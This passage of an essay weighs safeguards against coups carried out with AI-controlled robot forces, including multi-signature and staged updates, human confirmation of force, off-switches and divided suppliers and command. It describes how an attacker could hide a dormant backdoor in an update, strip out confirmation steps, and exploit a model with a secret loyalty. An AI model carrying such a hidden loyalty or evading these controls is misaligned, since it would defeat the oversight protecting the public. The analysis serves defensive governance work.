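Requiring more signatures makes it easier to block an update. A plotter has to stop three holders from signing in a 3-of-5 scheme, but only one in a 5-of-5 scheme. Ordinary absences can also delay an update, even when a robot maker needs to repair a flaw overnight. If each holder is unavailable 5 percent of the time, at least three of the five are almost always available, but all five are available only 77 percent of the time.

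### Slower updates

Staged updates limit how many machines a bad update reaches before someone notices. The police might send each update to 100 robots in the first week, 1,000 in the second and the remaining 8,900 in the third. If a malicious update stops robots as soon as they install it, the attacker stops 100 and the police cancel the later stages. His reach *r* falls from about 80 percent to 1 percent. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed far fewer computers if the company had released it this way.

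An attacker can program the robots to behave normally until a date after the last stage. He still reaches as many robots as he would without stages, but the police have three weeks to find the tampering. This lowers his success chance *s* by an amount that depends on how closely they look. A crew that watches only for crashes won't find a dormant backdoor like the one in SolarWinds' updates.

Stages also delay repairs. In this example, most robots keep a known flaw for at least two weeks, and during that time an attacker can study the repair to learn what it fixes. Police forces would probably want an emergency channel that skips the stages, and an attacker would then try to get his update sent through it. Stages add little to *F*, since the attacker writes nearly the same software with or without them. The owner's extra spending is mostly on staff who watch the test robots and support two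 versions at once.

### A person who confirms each order

A government can also require a person to confirm orders to use force. Suppose 100 operators each supervise 100 robots. An attacker who wants 3,000 robots to fight for him now needs 30 operators as well as the key. If each operator has a 5 percent chance of reporting him, the chance that none of the 30 does is about 21 percent. So confirmation brings back much of the cost and danger of bribing people.

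The confirmation helps only if the attacker can't remove it. If the robot's main software handles the confirmation, a malicious update can delete that step. A separate circuit that unlocks the weapon, with its own key and no connection to the update channel, would be much harder to bypass. It would lower *r* for an attacker who wants the robots to fight, but not for one who wants them to stop working.

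Confirmation also takes time, which an army may not have. If an operator supervises 100 robots and each needs a decision every ten minutes, the operator has six seconds per decision and will probably start approving everything. If the enemy jams the radio link, the robots have to wait or act without confirmation. Staffing 100 of these operator posts around the clock, enough for 10,000 robots, takes about 500 people. At $80,000 each, they cost $40 million a year, or $4,000 per robot.

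Forethought suggests a remote off-switch for emergencies that people control and that doesn't depend on the AI model's judgement. This would help against a model with a secret loyalty. But if one switch controlled every robot, an attacker who gained control of it could stop nearly the whole force. Separate switches for separate parts of the force would reduce that danger.

### Rival guards

Rulers have long divided their human enforcers for similar reasons. Many keep presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. Using 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries, De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist and less because the forces found it harder to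 coordinate.

A presidential guard resists a coup partly because its members would lose their positions under the new regime. Robots have no such motive, so splitting them into five fleets makes it harder to turn them all but doesn't make the loyal fleets fight. Designers have to program them to resist and to recognise which side is breaking the law. If the loyal fleets stand by instead, a plotter who controls one fleet may win.

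Dividing human forces has serious drawbacks. It did not reduce the number of coup attempts, according to Hamilton College's summary of the study. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, reports that creating a new rival force raised the risk of an attempt in the following year. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin says that rival forces cause resentment in the army and make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

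Rival forces can also weaken a country against foreign enemies. De Bruin told Hamilton College that counterbalancing can harm military effectiveness, though she didn't say by how much. Forces that train separately and distrust each other are likely to cooperate badly in a war. Syrian units fought each other near Hama over conflicting orders, an example of poor coordination, although rivalry may not have been the cause.

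Robots won't resent a rival fleet, so this form of division may provoke fewer coups. The risk of civil war remains, since robots that resist a coup may have to fight those that have joined it. Division would also still make the force less effective militarily if the fleets can't share targets, spare parts or maps. Money might be less of an obstacle than it used to be. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that producing *N* independent versions of a program costs about *N* times as much as producing one, but that language models have greatly reduced the cost of each. If all the suppliers use the same language model to save money, however, they reintroduce a common cause of failure.

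### Who would agree to divide control

A ruler has good reason to want several models, because they protect him against foreign hackers and disloyal suppliers, but he has less reason to share command over them. A force that runs on five models is well protected against someone who steals the key to one of them. If all five obey the ruler, though, he can still turn the whole force by himself.

Forethought recommends dividing both supply and command. It wants armies to buy from several providers, so that no single provider could carry out a coup by subverting its own products, and different AI projects to supply the systems that design and control the weapons. It suggests two ways to divide command. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general still has to work through human subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of machines could act together, but only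 on orders that several people approve, with more approvals for bigger changes of aim and possibly a court that can veto illegal orders.

Under the first arrangement, plotters would still need to win people's cooperation, as they do now, but officers could also still follow one another into a coup. The second needs fewer people and is better suited to fast, coordinated operations, but a plotter would have fewer people to persuade.

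The United States has taken a small step towards using several suppliers. In May 2026, its military cleared eight companies to provide AI on classified networks, partly to avoid "AI vendor lock", according to an account by Fudan University. Avoiding lock-in has more to do with bargaining power than with preventing coups, and the decision does not divide command. If most units choose the same company's model, having eight approved suppliers will provide little protection.

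Forethought thinks leaders may use their authority to press for machines loyal to them. In a war, a head of state can argue that extra approvals will get people killed, and he may be right. A ruler can also refuse to split control because he fears the army. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) notes that dictators who split up their forces run a significant risk of military retaliation, and suggests that success depends on timing. Generals could object in the same way to a plan that removes robots from their control, even if the robots would not resist it.

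Forethought thinks that many leaders would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity, so even safeguards that a determined ruler could remove would prevent some attempts. It also recommends writing limits into contracts with AI companies, because a government can't change those terms alone. Its main hope is that leaders will agree to share control while none of them knows who would otherwise end up with all of it. Once a president has sole command of a large robot force, he knows it would be him and has much less reason to agree.
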